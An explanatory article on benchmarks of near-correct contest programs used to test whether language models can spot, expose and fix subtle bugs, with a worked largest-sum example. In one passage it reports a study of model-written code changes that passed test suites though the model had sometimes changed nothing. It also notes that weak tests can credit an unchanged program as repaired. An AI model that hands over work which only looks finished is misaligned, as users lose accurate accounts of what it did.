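# Benchmarks of near-correct code for testing whether language models can find and fix bugs

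## What near-correct code is and how it is judged

A near-correct solution is a wrong program that passes most of a judge's tests. A programmer who forgets one unusual case, or writes "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", typically produces code like this, which runs, prints plausible answers and fails on only a few inputs. Since 2025, several research groups have gathered such programs into benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring) to test whether large language models, the systems behind AI coding assistants, can find and fix the mistake. Most of the programs are attempts at programming contest problems, because contests already have a strict, automatic way to decide whether a program is right.

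### How a contest judge decides

A contest problem begins with a statement, which describes the task, the format of the input and output, and the limits on the input (for instance, that a list holds between 1 and 100,000 numbers). The statement usually comes with a few sample inputs and their answers. Contestants send their programs to an online judge, a website that runs each program on inputs the contestants cannot see and compares its output with the expected output. The official tests are the inputs and expected outputs that a site or dataset uses to decide whether to accept a program.

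Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, a specification for sharing contest problems, requires some metadata, the statement, at least one secret test, at least one accepted solution and an input validator. The accepted solution can serve as the reference solution, a program that the judges assume is correct and whose output they use as the right answer. The input validator checks whether a proposed input obeys the statement's format and limits. In the Kattis format, it exits with code 42 if the input is valid, and any other code counts as a rejection. This check is needed because a program that only has to handle 100,000 numbers can fail on a list of 100,001 without having a bug.

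The judge gives a verdict on each test. On Codeforces, a large contest site, a program passes a test only if it exits with return code 0, stays within the time and memory limits, and prints the correct answer, according to rules that the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, posted on its blog. Otherwise the verdict is "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded", "memory limit exceeded", or "runtime error", which covers crashes such as a division by zero. Most near-correct benchmarks concentrate on wrong-answer failures, in which a program finishes within the limits but prints an incorrect output.

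Contestants learn very little of this. At the 2025 Japanese round of the ICPC, a university contest, the system decided a verdict for every input and then combined them into one overall verdict, and according to the contest's *Judging Notes* the contestants saw only the overall one. Many judges do not even run all the tests. The Kattis format makes judging stop at the first failure unless the problem's author changes the setting, and a Codeforces verdict such as "wrong answer on test 5" gives the position of the first failure and nothing about the tests after it. A researcher who wants to know how nearly correct a program is therefore has to run it on every official test and count:

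$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{\text{number of official tests the program passes}}{\text{number of official tests}}$$

A program that passes 19 of 20 tests has a pass rate of 95%. Its failure vector lists the result of each test, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. Two programs with the same pass rate can have quite different failure vectors.

Sometimes a wrong program passes every test the judge runs. Codeforces builds this possibility into its contests by judging programs during the contest on only a small set of "pretests". In an early post on the rules, Codeforces said that there are usually 2 to 10 pretests, that they typically leave out the largest inputs and the corner cases, and that passing them shows only that a solution is "quite reasonable". A contestant whose program has passed the pretests may lock it, giving up the right to resubmit, and then read rivals' programs and propose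 inputs to break them. A hack is a valid input, submitted by another user, that breaks a program the judge had accepted, even if only provisionally. A contestant earns 100 points for a hack and loses 50 for a failed attempt.

On the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a community-run Chinese site, a successful hack also changes the official tests. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the input validator checks the proposed input, then the judge runs the reference solution and the targeted program on it and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the judge adds the input to the problem's extra tests and reruns every full-score submission. The paper calls errors overt if the standard tests expose them and covert if the tests miss them.

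Hacks are good evidence that a program is wrong, but a poor measure of how subtle the error is. *Codehacks* (2025), a dataset of successful hacks from Codeforces, cautions that an easy input may have been enough to break a program if the problem started with few tests, and that a problem with thorough tests may have no successful hacks.

### An example: the largest sum

Consider a simple problem. Given a list of at least one whole number, print the largest sum of a non-empty contiguous run, meaning one or more neighbouring numbers. For the list [4, −1, 2] the answer is 5, the sum of all three. Here is a near-correct solution in Python:

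```python
def largest_sum(numbers):
    best = 0
    current = 0
    for x in numbers:
        current = max(x, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

The program reads the list once from left to right. At each number, it sets `current` to the largest sum of any run that ends there, which is either the number alone or the number plus the previous value of `current`. `best` keeps the largest value of `current` so far. The method is sound and fast, but the first line of the body introduces a bug by starting `best` at 0.

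The program correctly returns 5 on [4, −1, 2], but on [−3, −1, −2] it returns 0 instead of −1, the sum of the run containing only the middle number. It fails exactly when every number is negative, because every run then has a negative sum but `best` never drops below its starting value of 0. If the list contains a number that is zero or more, that number alone is a run with a sum of at least 0, so starting `best` at 0 doesn't change the result.

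The mistake is easy to make because the same code would be correct if the statement allowed an empty run instead of requiring a "non-empty" one. An empty run has a sum of 0 by convention, so 0 would then be the right answer for an all-negative list.

The bug is also easy to miss. A tester who draws ten numbers at random, each as likely to be negative as positive, gets an all-negative list about once in a thousand tries. The program's pass rate therefore depends on which tests the setters include. If one of 20 official tests is an all-negative list, the program has a pass rate of 95% and its error is overt. If none is, the judge accepts the program and the error stays covert until somebody hacks it.

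### Why builders want such code

A syntax error stops a program before it starts, and a crash is plain to anyone who runs the program on the input that causes it, but a wrong answer looks like any other answer. Somebody who runs the largest-sum program on [−3, −1, −2] sees 0 and has to work out that it should have been −1. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore discards runtime errors as trivially detectable and keeps only wrong answers. The benchmark of the same name came out in March 2026 from Salesforce AI Research, Nanyang Technological University and the Singaporean research agency A*STAR, and it contains 173 buggy programs that models wrote for contest problems.

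Their other reason is practical. As people hand more programming over to models, the code that reaches a human reviewer has often already passed the visible tests, but Bansal and colleagues observe that it can still fail silently on boundary inputs. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports falling trust in the output of AI tools in a survey of more than 49,000 developers. Their main frustration, cited by 66%, was with solutions that are "almost right, but not quite", according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*.

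Surveys record impressions, but two studies examined the code itself. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. Maintainers also reject code for reasons other than bugs, so this figure doesn't measure how many changes contained hidden errors. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examines errors more directly. The study replaced human-written changes to open-source projects with model-written versions, reran the projects' test suites, and inspected 212 of the results by hand to learn why code could pass and still be wrong. In some cases the model had attempted a fix that did not work; in others it had changed nothing, though the prompt asked for a change. Both studies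 include models from 2025 or earlier, so the proportions will have changed since, but a test suite can pass wrong code whichever model wrote it.

### Three tasks: judge, expose, repair

Researchers ask models to decide whether a near-correct program is wrong, produce an input that makes it fail, and repair it. VIBEPASS calls these three roles Judge, Tester and Debugger.

Judging is the easiest task to score well on by guessing. If every program in a benchmark is faulty, a model that always answers "wrong" gets a perfect score. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Beyond the Verdict* and respond with USACO-JUDGE, an October 2026 benchmark from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and Amazon that mixes accepted and unaccepted programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The model must also support a suspected failure with an input that breaks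 the program. A valid input on which the program fails proves the program wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove it correct. For example, one could run the largest-sum program on a million lists that each contain a positive number and never see it fail.

Exposing the bug means producing a fault-triggering test, a valid input with its correct output, on which the buggy program gives a different output. Bansal and colleagues write the test as a pair, with $t_i$ for the input and $t_o$ for the expected output, and require that

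$$S_{\text{buggy}}(t_i) \neq t_o \quad\text{and}\quad S_{\text{silver}}(t_i) = t_o,$$

where $S_{\text{buggy}}$ is the faulty program and $S_{\text{silver}}$ the reference solution. They call the reference "silver" rather than "gold" because it has only passed the official tests, which may be incomplete. Four attempts at exposing the largest-sum bug show how the conditions work:

| Proposed input | Proposed output | Buggy program's output | Result |
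|---|---|---|---|
| [4, −1, 2] | 5 | 5 | A valid test that exposes nothing |
| [−3, −1, −2] | −6 | 0 | The input exposes the bug, but the expected output is wrong |
| [ ] | 0 | 0 | The validator rejects the empty list |
| [−3, −1, −2] | −1 | 0 | A fault-triggering test |

A Tester can thus choose an input that doesn't expose the bug or predict the wrong output. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately, as "attack rate" (how often the input makes the faulty program disagree with the reference) and "output accuracy" (how often the predicted output is correct). The group, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, built MBPP+Fix (Hard) in February 2025. It contains 170 Python exercises, each with a subtly faulty model-written solution.

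Other benchmarks ask the model only for an input and use a reference solution to produce the correct output. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a set of 324 incorrect Codeforces submissions for models to break. The model writes a short program that prints the input, so it can build a list of 100,000 numbers without writing them all out. The paper treats a counterexample to a program as a small, checkable case of refuting a scientific claim. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TestCase-Eval, which draws on 100,000 incorrect Codeforces submissions and bases one of its two tasks on hacking.

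In its other task, the model sees only the problem statement and writes a batch of tests, which earns credit for every wrong program it catches. TC-Bench is built around this kind of test-writing. Luo, Huang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology and other Chinese universities assembled it in October 2025 from 9,347 wrong submissions to 877 contest problems (*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*). TC-Bench uses the wrong programs to measure how good the tests are, and the model does not have to diagnose any of them.

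How much the model knows beforehand also matters. In a bug-aware setting, the researchers tell the model that the program is wrong, so it only has to find where. In a bug-discovery setting, the model must decide whether anything is wrong before it looks for an input that exposes the bug. A model that accepts the largest-sum program as correct never tries an all-negative list.

In a repair task, the model must correct a faulty program. For the largest-sum program, replacing `best = 0` with `best = numbers[0]` is enough, since the first number alone is always a permitted run. VIBEPASS counts a repair as successful only if the new program passes every official test. Depending on the setting, the model receives a test, writes its own first, or works without one. UOJ-Bench, which Xu and colleagues built with the Universal Online Judge in June 2026 from its users' submissions, includes both hacking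 and repair. Its repair task requires a minimal patch, so that the model fixes the given program instead of writing a new one. Both benchmarks use the official tests to decide whether a repair worked, so if those tests contained no all-negative list, the unchanged largest-sum program would count as repaired.

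## Where the wrong solutions come from

Builders of a near-correct code benchmark can collect people's failed contest submissions, sample wrong programs from language models, or plant bugs in correct programs. The source determines whose mistakes the tested model has to find, and a model that is good at finding one sort of mistake may be worse at finding another.

### Programs that people submitted

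Online judges receive huge numbers of failed attempts, so researchers need little effort to create examples of human mistakes. Most of their effort goes into obtaining the code and sorting it.

REFUTE contains one wrong submission for each of 324 problems, which Sinha and colleagues selected from 647 problems in Codeforces contests between January 2024 and January 2025. They used recent contests because a model may have seen older problems, and discussions of them, during training. Codeforces also doesn't publish the full input that broke a submission unless it is trivial, so a model can't look the answer up. All but seven of the programs are in C++, and they come from 304 programmers. Sinha and colleagues preferred submissions that other users had hacked and submissions by programmers with high contest ratings, so the set leans towards the mistakes of strong programmers.

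In 21 submissions, the contestant had deliberately inserted code that gives a wrong output only when one particular, unlikely number appears in the input. In the largest-sum program, the line `if numbers[0] == 73951: return 0` would have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the contestants may have wanted to bait hackers. Random testing almost never hits the number, so these submissions had passed a filter that removed any program a random test generator could break within a minute. But anyone who reads the code will notice the odd constant and can break the program by putting it in the input. A model that does this hasn't found a flaw in the algorithm, so a human expert went through the submissions and removed all 21, about 6% of those left at that stage.

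Yang and colleagues needed far more programs for TestCase-Eval's test-writing task. They crawled the complete submission logs of 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 and initially drew 100 wrong programs per problem in each of C++, Python and Java. They report 118,611 programs after filtering in the appendix, but 100,000 in the main text. Equal sampling allows comparison between the languages but doesn't reflect their use on Codeforces, where C++ is far more popular. They also required at least 1,000 incorrect submissions per problem, which favours problems that many people attempted.

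Max Hort and Leon Moonen of Norway's Simula Research Laboratory built *Codehacks* from Codeforces hacks, which are inputs meant to show that a submitted program is wrong. They downloaded about a million hacking attempts through the site's API, of which 393,382 had succeeded. The API truncates long inputs, so they discarded 104,765 successful hacks that nobody could rerun, leaving 288,617 for 5,578 problems. The site's robots.txt file disallows crawling of the hacked submissions, so they searched a public dataset from 2018 instead and recovered the source code of only 2,196. *Codehacks* therefore has few failures that only a very large input can trigger, and its programs date from 2018 or earlier.

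Xu and colleagues found wrong solutions for UOJ-Bench more easily, because the Universal Online Judge has an open archive with over 2,000 successful hacks. According to Deng and colleagues, the benchmark's hacking task contains 479 submissions with overt errors and 1,046 with covert ones.

Researchers can also search for covert errors themselves instead of waiting for a hacker to expose them. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes a search through CodeContests+, a dataset of contest problems and submissions, for programs whose correctness label differed from the verdict of the original, weaker tests. The search found about 6,000 pairs of problem and submission with this mismatch.

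All of these collections contain mistakes people made while solving short, self-contained puzzles, mostly in C++. Python code written by a model may contain different mistakes.

### Programs that models wrote

Researchers get wrong programs from a model by giving it the same problem several times and keeping the answers that fail the official tests. The answers differ because the model chooses each piece of text partly at random, and researchers control how random the choices are with a setting called temperature. They don't need to crawl a website, and they know which model wrote each program.

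Wrong solutions are hard to collect mainly because a good model solves most problems. Bansal and colleagues started VIBEPASS with 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of contest problems. They removed problems that had unsuitable tests or that at least two of three trial models could solve, which left 170. The resulting bugs come from problems that are hard for models, so they may differ from the bugs models produce in routine work.

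Bansal and colleagues then took 5 to 10 samples per problem from each of 15 models, ranging from GPT-5 Nano to Claude Opus 4.5. Even five samples each would produce 12,600 programs for the 168 problems, but they report 2,184 candidates, or 13 per problem. The paper does not explain the difference.

The only human-written candidates are accepted programs, which Bansal and colleagues used as reference solutions. All the buggy programs are model-written, so VIBEPASS cannot show whether a model's mistakes are harder to find than a person's.

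Prasad and colleagues used much smaller models for MBPP+Fix and its Hard version. They collected 16 solutions to each of 375 short Python exercises from six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Such models take little compute to run and often fail, even on simple exercises. For 325 of the 375 exercises, at least one of the 16 solutions was wrong. They picked one faulty program per exercise at random, and for the Hard version they drew only from programs that were already partly correct. A drawback is that the errors come from small models from 2024 or earlier, on exercises that larger models have long been able to solve.

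USACO-JUDGE is unusual in including both human and model programs. Its 900 programs come from five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and five human competitive programmers. In principle, this allows a comparison of human and model errors on the same problems, but the main results that Deng and colleagues report divide the programs by difficulty and don't separate them by who or what wrote them.

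### Whether it matters who wrote the bug

In its tests, *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found no support for the idea that models are especially likely to miss their own mistakes, or that strong models make subtler mistakes than weak ones. A model might be expected to miss its own mistakes because whatever misled it while writing the code could mislead it again while checking.

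The Counterfeit Conundrum sampled programs at a moderate temperature of 0.6 from three families of open models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. It kept wrong programs that passed a weak check and called them "counterfeits". For problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, a program had to pass at least 10% of the tests. For problems from ODEX, a set of tasks that use Python libraries, it only had to be valid Python and shorter than 500 characters, so many counterfeits were much further from correct than the programs in VIBEPASS or REFUTE.

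The researchers then had each model judge programs from several generators, including itself, and predict their output. The models' relative performance was similar whichever model had written the programs. If models had particular trouble spotting their own errors, each should have done noticeably worse on its own programs. Gu and colleagues also compared counterfeits from two stronger models, with 33 and 34 billion parameters, with those from two weaker ones, and found no significant difference in how hard it was to judge them or predict their output.

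The filter may account for part of the second finding. A weak model makes more blunders, but the filter discards them and leaves its more plausible failures, which may look much like a strong model's. If so, benchmark builders such as Prasad and colleagues can sample from cheap models and still hope to get difficult bugs.

Both findings come from models that are several generations old, and no later study seems to have repeated the comparison directly. VIBEPASS has some of the data needed to do so. Five of the 12 models that Bansal and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also among the 15 that wrote candidate programs, but the published results don't separate a model's performance on its own bugs from its performance on the others.

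*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that language models' bug patterns often overlap with common human errors, because models learn from human code that contains mistakes. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven models completed code at places where programmers had introduced bugs. The models produced correct and buggy completions about equally often, and 44.44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones. But *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites work by Tambon and colleagues that identified ten bug patterns in model-written code that differ from human bugs. Human submissions are therefore a reasonable substitute for some model errors but will miss others.

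### Bugs planted in correct code

Planting bugs in correct code gives benchmark builders the most control. They have the correct version from the start, know where the bug is, and can create as many bugs of each type as they like.

To build *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 correct solutions from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. For each solution, they named a type of bug and asked for a faulty version with a short explanation. They preferred this to existing collections of real bugs partly because models had probably seen those in training. An automatic check, which 79.2% of 3,000 attempts passed, required among other things that the new program fail at least one test. The finished set has 4,253 programs in C++, Java and Python.

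Few of the programs resemble near-correct code. Only 590 contain a single logic error. In another 761 the only bug is a syntax error, such as a missing colon, and 2,218 combine two, three or four bugs. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues, 2026) reports that 832 of the 1,414 Python programs are not valid Python. Some programs contain comments that point out the bug, such as "Here is the bug".

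Szalontai and colleagues tried to plant more realistic bugs by training a model on mistakes people had made. They searched CodeNet, an archive of almost 14 million contest submissions, for pairs of similar programs that the same person had submitted for the same problem, one accepted and one marked as a wrong answer. They found 10,310 pairs and used them to train WizardCoder, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to turn the correct program into the wrong one.

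When asked to write out the whole faulty program, models often returned the original unchanged. The researchers therefore trained WizardCoder to write a "diff", a list of the lines to delete and insert, which a separate step applies to the program. For the largest-sum program, a diff could delete `best = numbers[0]` and insert `best = 0`.

Szalontai and colleagues took 10 samples for each of 3,438 correct programs, then removed duplicates, invalid code, programs that still passed every test and programs that had changed too much. The remaining 12,629 buggy programs make up their benchmark, MegaBugFix. About 37% of the samples were kept, so each buggy program took fewer than three samples to produce. The median change is three lines, which is enough for a small slip but usually too little to represent a programmer's choice of the wrong algorithm. Programs that failed every test also qualified,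 so many of the programs may be far from correct.

As evidence that the bugs are realistic, Szalontai and colleagues trained four small models to fix them and found that the models then did better on two other benchmarks. People planted the bugs in one of these benchmarks, HumanEvalFix, so the improvement there shows only that training on one set of planted bugs helps with another.

*Tricky²* (2026) combines two sources by having GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model each add a bug to programs that already contain one written by a human. It justifies planting bugs by arguing that collecting natural model errors at scale is infeasible, because there is too little information about which code a model wrote. That is a real obstacle for code in existing projects, but not for contest problems, where researchers can generate the programs themselves. Deng and colleagues did this to train their own bug-finding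 model, gathering 20,000 model-written programs for 6,145 problems. The judge had not accepted 85% of the programs.

Prasad and colleagues used planted bugs for training and natural ones for testing. To plant the bugs, they asked a model to imagine it was a teaching assistant and insert errors that students might make into correct code. A few unnatural bugs do little harm among the tens of thousands of examples that training needs, but they would distort the score on a test set of 170 programs.

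### Planted and natural bugs compared

The best-controlled comparison comes from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 models reviewed code that describes digital circuits. For each of 42 designs, they judged one version with a natural bug, which a model had made while writing the code, and another with a planted bug, which changed a single operator in the correct code. Across 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed 28 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 planted ones (1.8%). Differences in task difficulty could not explain this result, since the designs were the same. Ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than planted ones, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

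*RTLReviewBench* suggests that a planted change stands out as one wrong symbol, while a model's own bug is part of code that the model generated to look right. Mechanical changes can also be too easy to catch with tests, as the largest-sum program shows. If a tool replaces the first `max` in the corrected program with `min`, the program returns 4 instead of 5 on [4, −1, 2], and an ordinary sample test exposes the bug. Changing `numbers[0]` to 0 is an equally small edit, but most tests miss the resulting error. A tool that picks edits at random will only occasionally pick the subtle one.

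*BugPilot* (2025) reports a similar result for larger software projects. In one of its methods, AI agents try to add a feature and accidentally break something else. These bugs were harder for the agents of the time to fix than those in existing synthetic datasets, and they were more efficient training data than bugs that agents inserted deliberately.

Prasad and colleagues also report a large gap. With their best method, a 7-billion-parameter model repaired 83% of the human-planted bugs in their version of HumanEvalFix but only 38% of the model-written bugs in MBPP+Fix. This gap is harder to interpret because the two sets use different problems and the programs with planted bugs initially failed every test. It may reflect how crude the planted bugs were.

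Other studies test whether planted bugs look natural. *SWE-Synth* (2025) had 11 experienced Python programmers label bugs as real or synthetic, and they were right 55.17% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise found no evidence that experts could reliably tell its planted bugs from natural ones. Tian and colleagues used models as judges instead. When asked which of two bugs was more likely to occur in practice, GPT-4 chose the DebugBench bug over one from QuixBugs, an older set of 40 short programs, 57.1% of the time. This is weak evidence because GPT-4 had planted the DebugBench bugs itself.

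A bug that looks plausible to an expert may still be easy to find. The participants in *SWE-Synth* judged plausibility with each faulty program shown next to its fix and an error log, so they did not have to find the mistake themselves, whereas a model taking a debugging benchmark does.

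## Keeping only the nearly correct ones

Most wrong programs are not nearly correct. The faulty programs that Prasad and colleagues picked at random for MBPP+Fix passed only 24.21% of their tests on average. Anyone building a benchmark of near-correct code therefore has to discard much of what they collect. They usually remove unsuitable problems first, then remove programs that crash or pass too few tests, and finally choose among the remaining programs for each problem. Each of these steps can also remove bugs that would have made good test material.

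Sinha and colleagues report how many problems each filter removed from REFUTE. Because each problem had only one submission, filtering out that submission also removed the problem.

| Reason for removal | Problems removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting collection from Codeforces) | – | 647 |
| The problem is interactive or allows several correct outputs | 152 | 495 |
| The problem's difficulty rating is below 1200 | 92 | 403 |
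| Random tests broke the chosen submission | 58 | 345 |
| The contestant had planted a bait for hackers | 21 | 324 |

### Unsuitable problems and easy ones

The largest cut in REFUTE removes interactive problems and problems with several correct outputs, regardless of the bugs in the submitted programs. In an interactive problem, the program exchanges messages with the judge, so there is no fixed input to propose. Problems with several correct outputs are excluded because REFUTE checks a proposed input by comparing the faulty program's output with the reference solution's. If the largest-sum problem asked for the position of the best run instead of its sum, the first and last numbers in [2, −5, 2] would be equally good answers, and a correct program could disagree with the reference. Excluding such problems avoids false alarms, but it leaves out every task that asks for any one of many valid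 constructions.

Bansal and colleagues likewise removed interactive problems from VIBEPASS, along with those that accept approximate answers and those whose official tests list different outputs for the same input.

Benchmark builders also remove easy problems. Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as contestants, and a contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem at their own rating. Sinha and colleagues dropped problems rated below 1200 because these need little algorithmic reasoning, so wrong solutions to them are more likely to contain trivial slips.

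For VIBEPASS, Bansal and colleagues judged a problem's difficulty by whether models could solve it. They started with 1,055 problems and removed the unsuitable ones and those that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve, which left 170. The contest sites label 89% of these 170 "medium" or "hard".

Bansal and colleagues state the rule in two ways. According to the main text, they kept problems that a majority of the three models failed to solve. According to the appendix, they excluded problems that the models solved within three attempts, with no mention of a majority. If Claude Sonnet 4 solved a problem on its second attempt and the other two models never did, the main text's rule would keep the problem, while the appendix's rule, read literally, would drop it. Anyone rebuilding the benchmark or extending it with newer problems would have to guess which rule to apply.

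Both rules assume that hard bugs are found mainly in hard problems, but the evidence for this is weak. Gu and colleagues grouped problems by how often a model could solve them, then checked how well the same model handled wrong programs for those problems. A model's accuracy at telling correct programs from wrong ones was almost unrelated to how easily it solved the problem. Models were only slightly better at repairing programs or predicting their output when the problem was easy. Gu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, but the largest-sum program illustrates the same point for current models. They can easily write a correct solution to that problem, so a filter like VIBEPASS's would remove it, along with the all-negative bug.

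Hard problems still have an advantage in a repair task. A model that can solve a problem from scratch can "repair" any faulty program by ignoring it and writing a new one. If the model can't solve the problem from scratch, it has to use the code it was given.

VIBEPASS then lost two of its 170 problems because Bansal and colleagues couldn't generate working input validators for them. Only 76 of the remaining 168 appear in the finished benchmark. They don't say what happened to the other 92, but each problem needed both an accepted human solution and at least one suitable wrong program. They gathered the accepted solutions by hand from LeetCode and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, which may be why the finished set has no problems from Codeforces, one of the original sources.

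### Crashes and timeouts

The next filter is how a program fails. VIBEPASS and REFUTE keep only programs that fail by giving a wrong answer, and Gu and colleagues did the same for their LeetCode problems. In VIBEPASS, Bansal and colleagues argue that a wrong answer reflects a failure to reason about what the code should do. For REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues wanted models to refute a program's logic rather than show that it was slow.

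A program that is merely slow may time out before it prints a correct answer, so Bansal and colleagues gave each candidate twice the contest site's time limit when they sorted correct programs from faulty ones.

The filter does discard some subtle bugs. Suppose a programmer fixes the largest-sum program by starting `best` at the larger of the first two numbers:

```python
best = max(numbers[0], numbers[1])
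```

The program is now correct for every list with two or more numbers, including all-negative ones, but it crashes on a list with only one number, such as [5]. Anyone who runs it on [5] will notice the crash, but thinking to test [5] takes the same kind of reasoning as thinking to test an all-negative list. A benchmark builder who keeps only programs that return wrong answers would still discard this one.

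The verdict also depends on the tests. Luo and colleagues noticed that some programs labeled "wrong answer" on the official tests crashed or ran out of time on newly generated inputs.

### The pass-rate window

Many builders then limit the pass rate. Gu and colleagues required at least 10% for their HumanEval programs and set no upper limit. Prasad and colleagues accepted 50–95% for MBPP+Fix (Hard), and Bansal and colleagues give a range of 10–90% for VIBEPASS.

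The lower limit is meant to remove programs that solve the wrong problem or use a hopeless method, since almost any test would expose them. A limit of 10% removes only the worst. Gu and colleagues used EvalPlus, an extended test collection that by Prasad and colleagues' count has about 775 tests per HumanEval problem, so a program could fail nearly 700 tests and still qualify.

Prasad and colleagues chose 50% because they expected partly correct programs to have subtler flaws, often in difficult corner cases. Their stricter limit raised the average pass rate from 24.21% in MBPP+Fix to 74.83% in the Hard version and reduced the number of exercises from 325 to 170.

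Even a 50% limit can let in a program that is far from correct. If a problem asks for a yes-or-no answer and the correct answer is "yes" in half of the tests, a program that always prints "yes" passes half of them. A pass rate is better evidence of near-correctness when the answer could be any of thousands of numbers, because a program is unlikely to print the right one by luck.

The upper limit is harder to justify, and neither Prasad and colleagues nor Bansal and colleagues explain theirs. One possible reason is that a program that fails only one test may be correct. The test's expected output could be wrong, or the problem statement could be ambiguous about that case. Several failures make a real bug more likely and give the builder several tests for checking a repair.

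But an upper limit removes the programs that are closest to correct. MBPP+Fix (Hard) has about 107 tests per exercise, and a program tested on that many must fail at least six to be included. With a limit of 90%, a program that fails exactly one test qualifies only if the problem has ten tests or fewer. The largest-sum program fails one test in 20 if the setters included a single all-negative list. That 95% pass rate would be too high for VIBEPASS and exactly at Prasad and colleagues' upper limit.

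Bansal and colleagues probably applied their range as a deliberate cut-off. They preferred programs with high pass rates, yet ended up with none above 90%. This isn't certain, because they report the range as a property of the finished set and don't list it among their filtering steps.

Other benchmarks don't limit how many tests an incorrect program may fail. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) describes a test-writing task built from C++ submissions in CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems. An incorrect submission qualifies if it compiles and fails at least one of up to 80 stored tests, so the task includes programs that fail every test as well as those that fail only one. Programs that fail every test make the task easier, because a model can expose them with almost any valid input. Luo and colleagues warn that unfiltered collections inflate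 scores in this way.

### Choosing among the candidates

A popular contest problem can have thousands of wrong submissions, so a builder needs some way to rank the ones that remain. Sinha and colleagues gave each candidate for REFUTE a score:

$$\text{score} = 10{,}000\,h + t + 10\,b$$

Here $h$ is 1 if somebody hacked the submission after the contest, when it had already passed all the official tests, and 0 otherwise. The variable $t$ is the number of tests the submission passed before its first wrong answer, and $b$ is 1 if the author has a Codeforces rating of 2000 or more, which marks a strong contestant, and 0 otherwise.

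Here are three invented submissions to a problem with 60 official tests. Ana, rated 1500, passed all 60 before another user hacked her submission. Boris, rated 2300, failed on test 43. Chen, rated 1700, failed on test 48.

| Author | $h$ | $t$ | $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 60 | 0 | 10,060 |
| Boris | 0 | 42 | 1 | 52 |
| Chen | 0 | 47 | 0 | 47 |

Ana's submission wins because it was hacked, which adds 10,000 points, far more than passing any realistic number of tests could add. A hacked submission therefore always beats one that failed the official tests. Without Ana, Boris would win even though Chen passed five more tests, because a high rating adds as many points as passing ten tests.

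REFUTE prioritizes programs that VIBEPASS's range would exclude. A hacked submission had a pass rate of 100% until somebody found the input that broke it, and Sinha and colleagues value such programs because the problem's own authors missed the mistake.

For the other submissions, $t$ is only a rough guide to how close a program is to correct, because it counts only the tests passed before the first failure. If Boris's program had failed test 43 and passed the remaining 17, its pass rate would be 98%, but its $t$ would still be 42. If the one test it failed had come third, $t$ would be 2. The median REFUTE submission passed 17 tests before it failed.

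The terms also don't seem to predict which bugs models find hard. Sinha and colleagues split the finished set into five groups by $t$, and again by the rating of each program's author, and measured how often DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, the two best models they tested, could break the programs. They found no clear trend in either case. However, they had already selected for high scores, and the full range of submissions might have shown a trend.

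Bansal and colleagues ran every candidate on all the official tests, so they could rank candidates directly by pass rate. For each problem, they took the wrong programs with the highest pass rates first, broke ties in favour of programs that fail different tests, and kept at most four. The limit prevents a few problems with many wrong solutions from dominating the benchmark.

The ranking probably had less influence than it appears to. VIBEPASS has 173 bugs for 76 problems, an average of 2.3 per problem. Since every problem has at least one bug, no more than 32 of them can have the full four. If the limit of four was the only restriction, the other 44 or more problems kept every program that had passed the earlier filters, whatever its rank. This would explain why at least a quarter of the bugs have pass rates of 43% or lower, despite the preference for high ones.

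### Trying random inputs

A faulty program can pass dozens of official tests and still fail within seconds on random inputs. A model can then produce a counterexample without understanding the code. To find such programs, Sinha and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model from early 2025, each problem statement without the faulty submission and had it write a random input generator. They ran each generator for up to a minute, comparing the submission's output with the reference solution's. This exposed bugs in 58 of the 403 submissions, about 14%, which they removed.

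The largest-sum program would probably have been among them. At 100 random lists of ten numbers per second, a minute allows 6,000 attempts. Each list is all-negative with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that at least one exposes the bug is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{6000} \approx 99.7\%.$$

With lists of three numbers, the bug would show up almost at once. But a generator that made only lists of 100,000 numbers would almost never produce an all-negative one, and the program would survive. The result therefore depends on the list sizes the model happened to choose, as well as on the bug.

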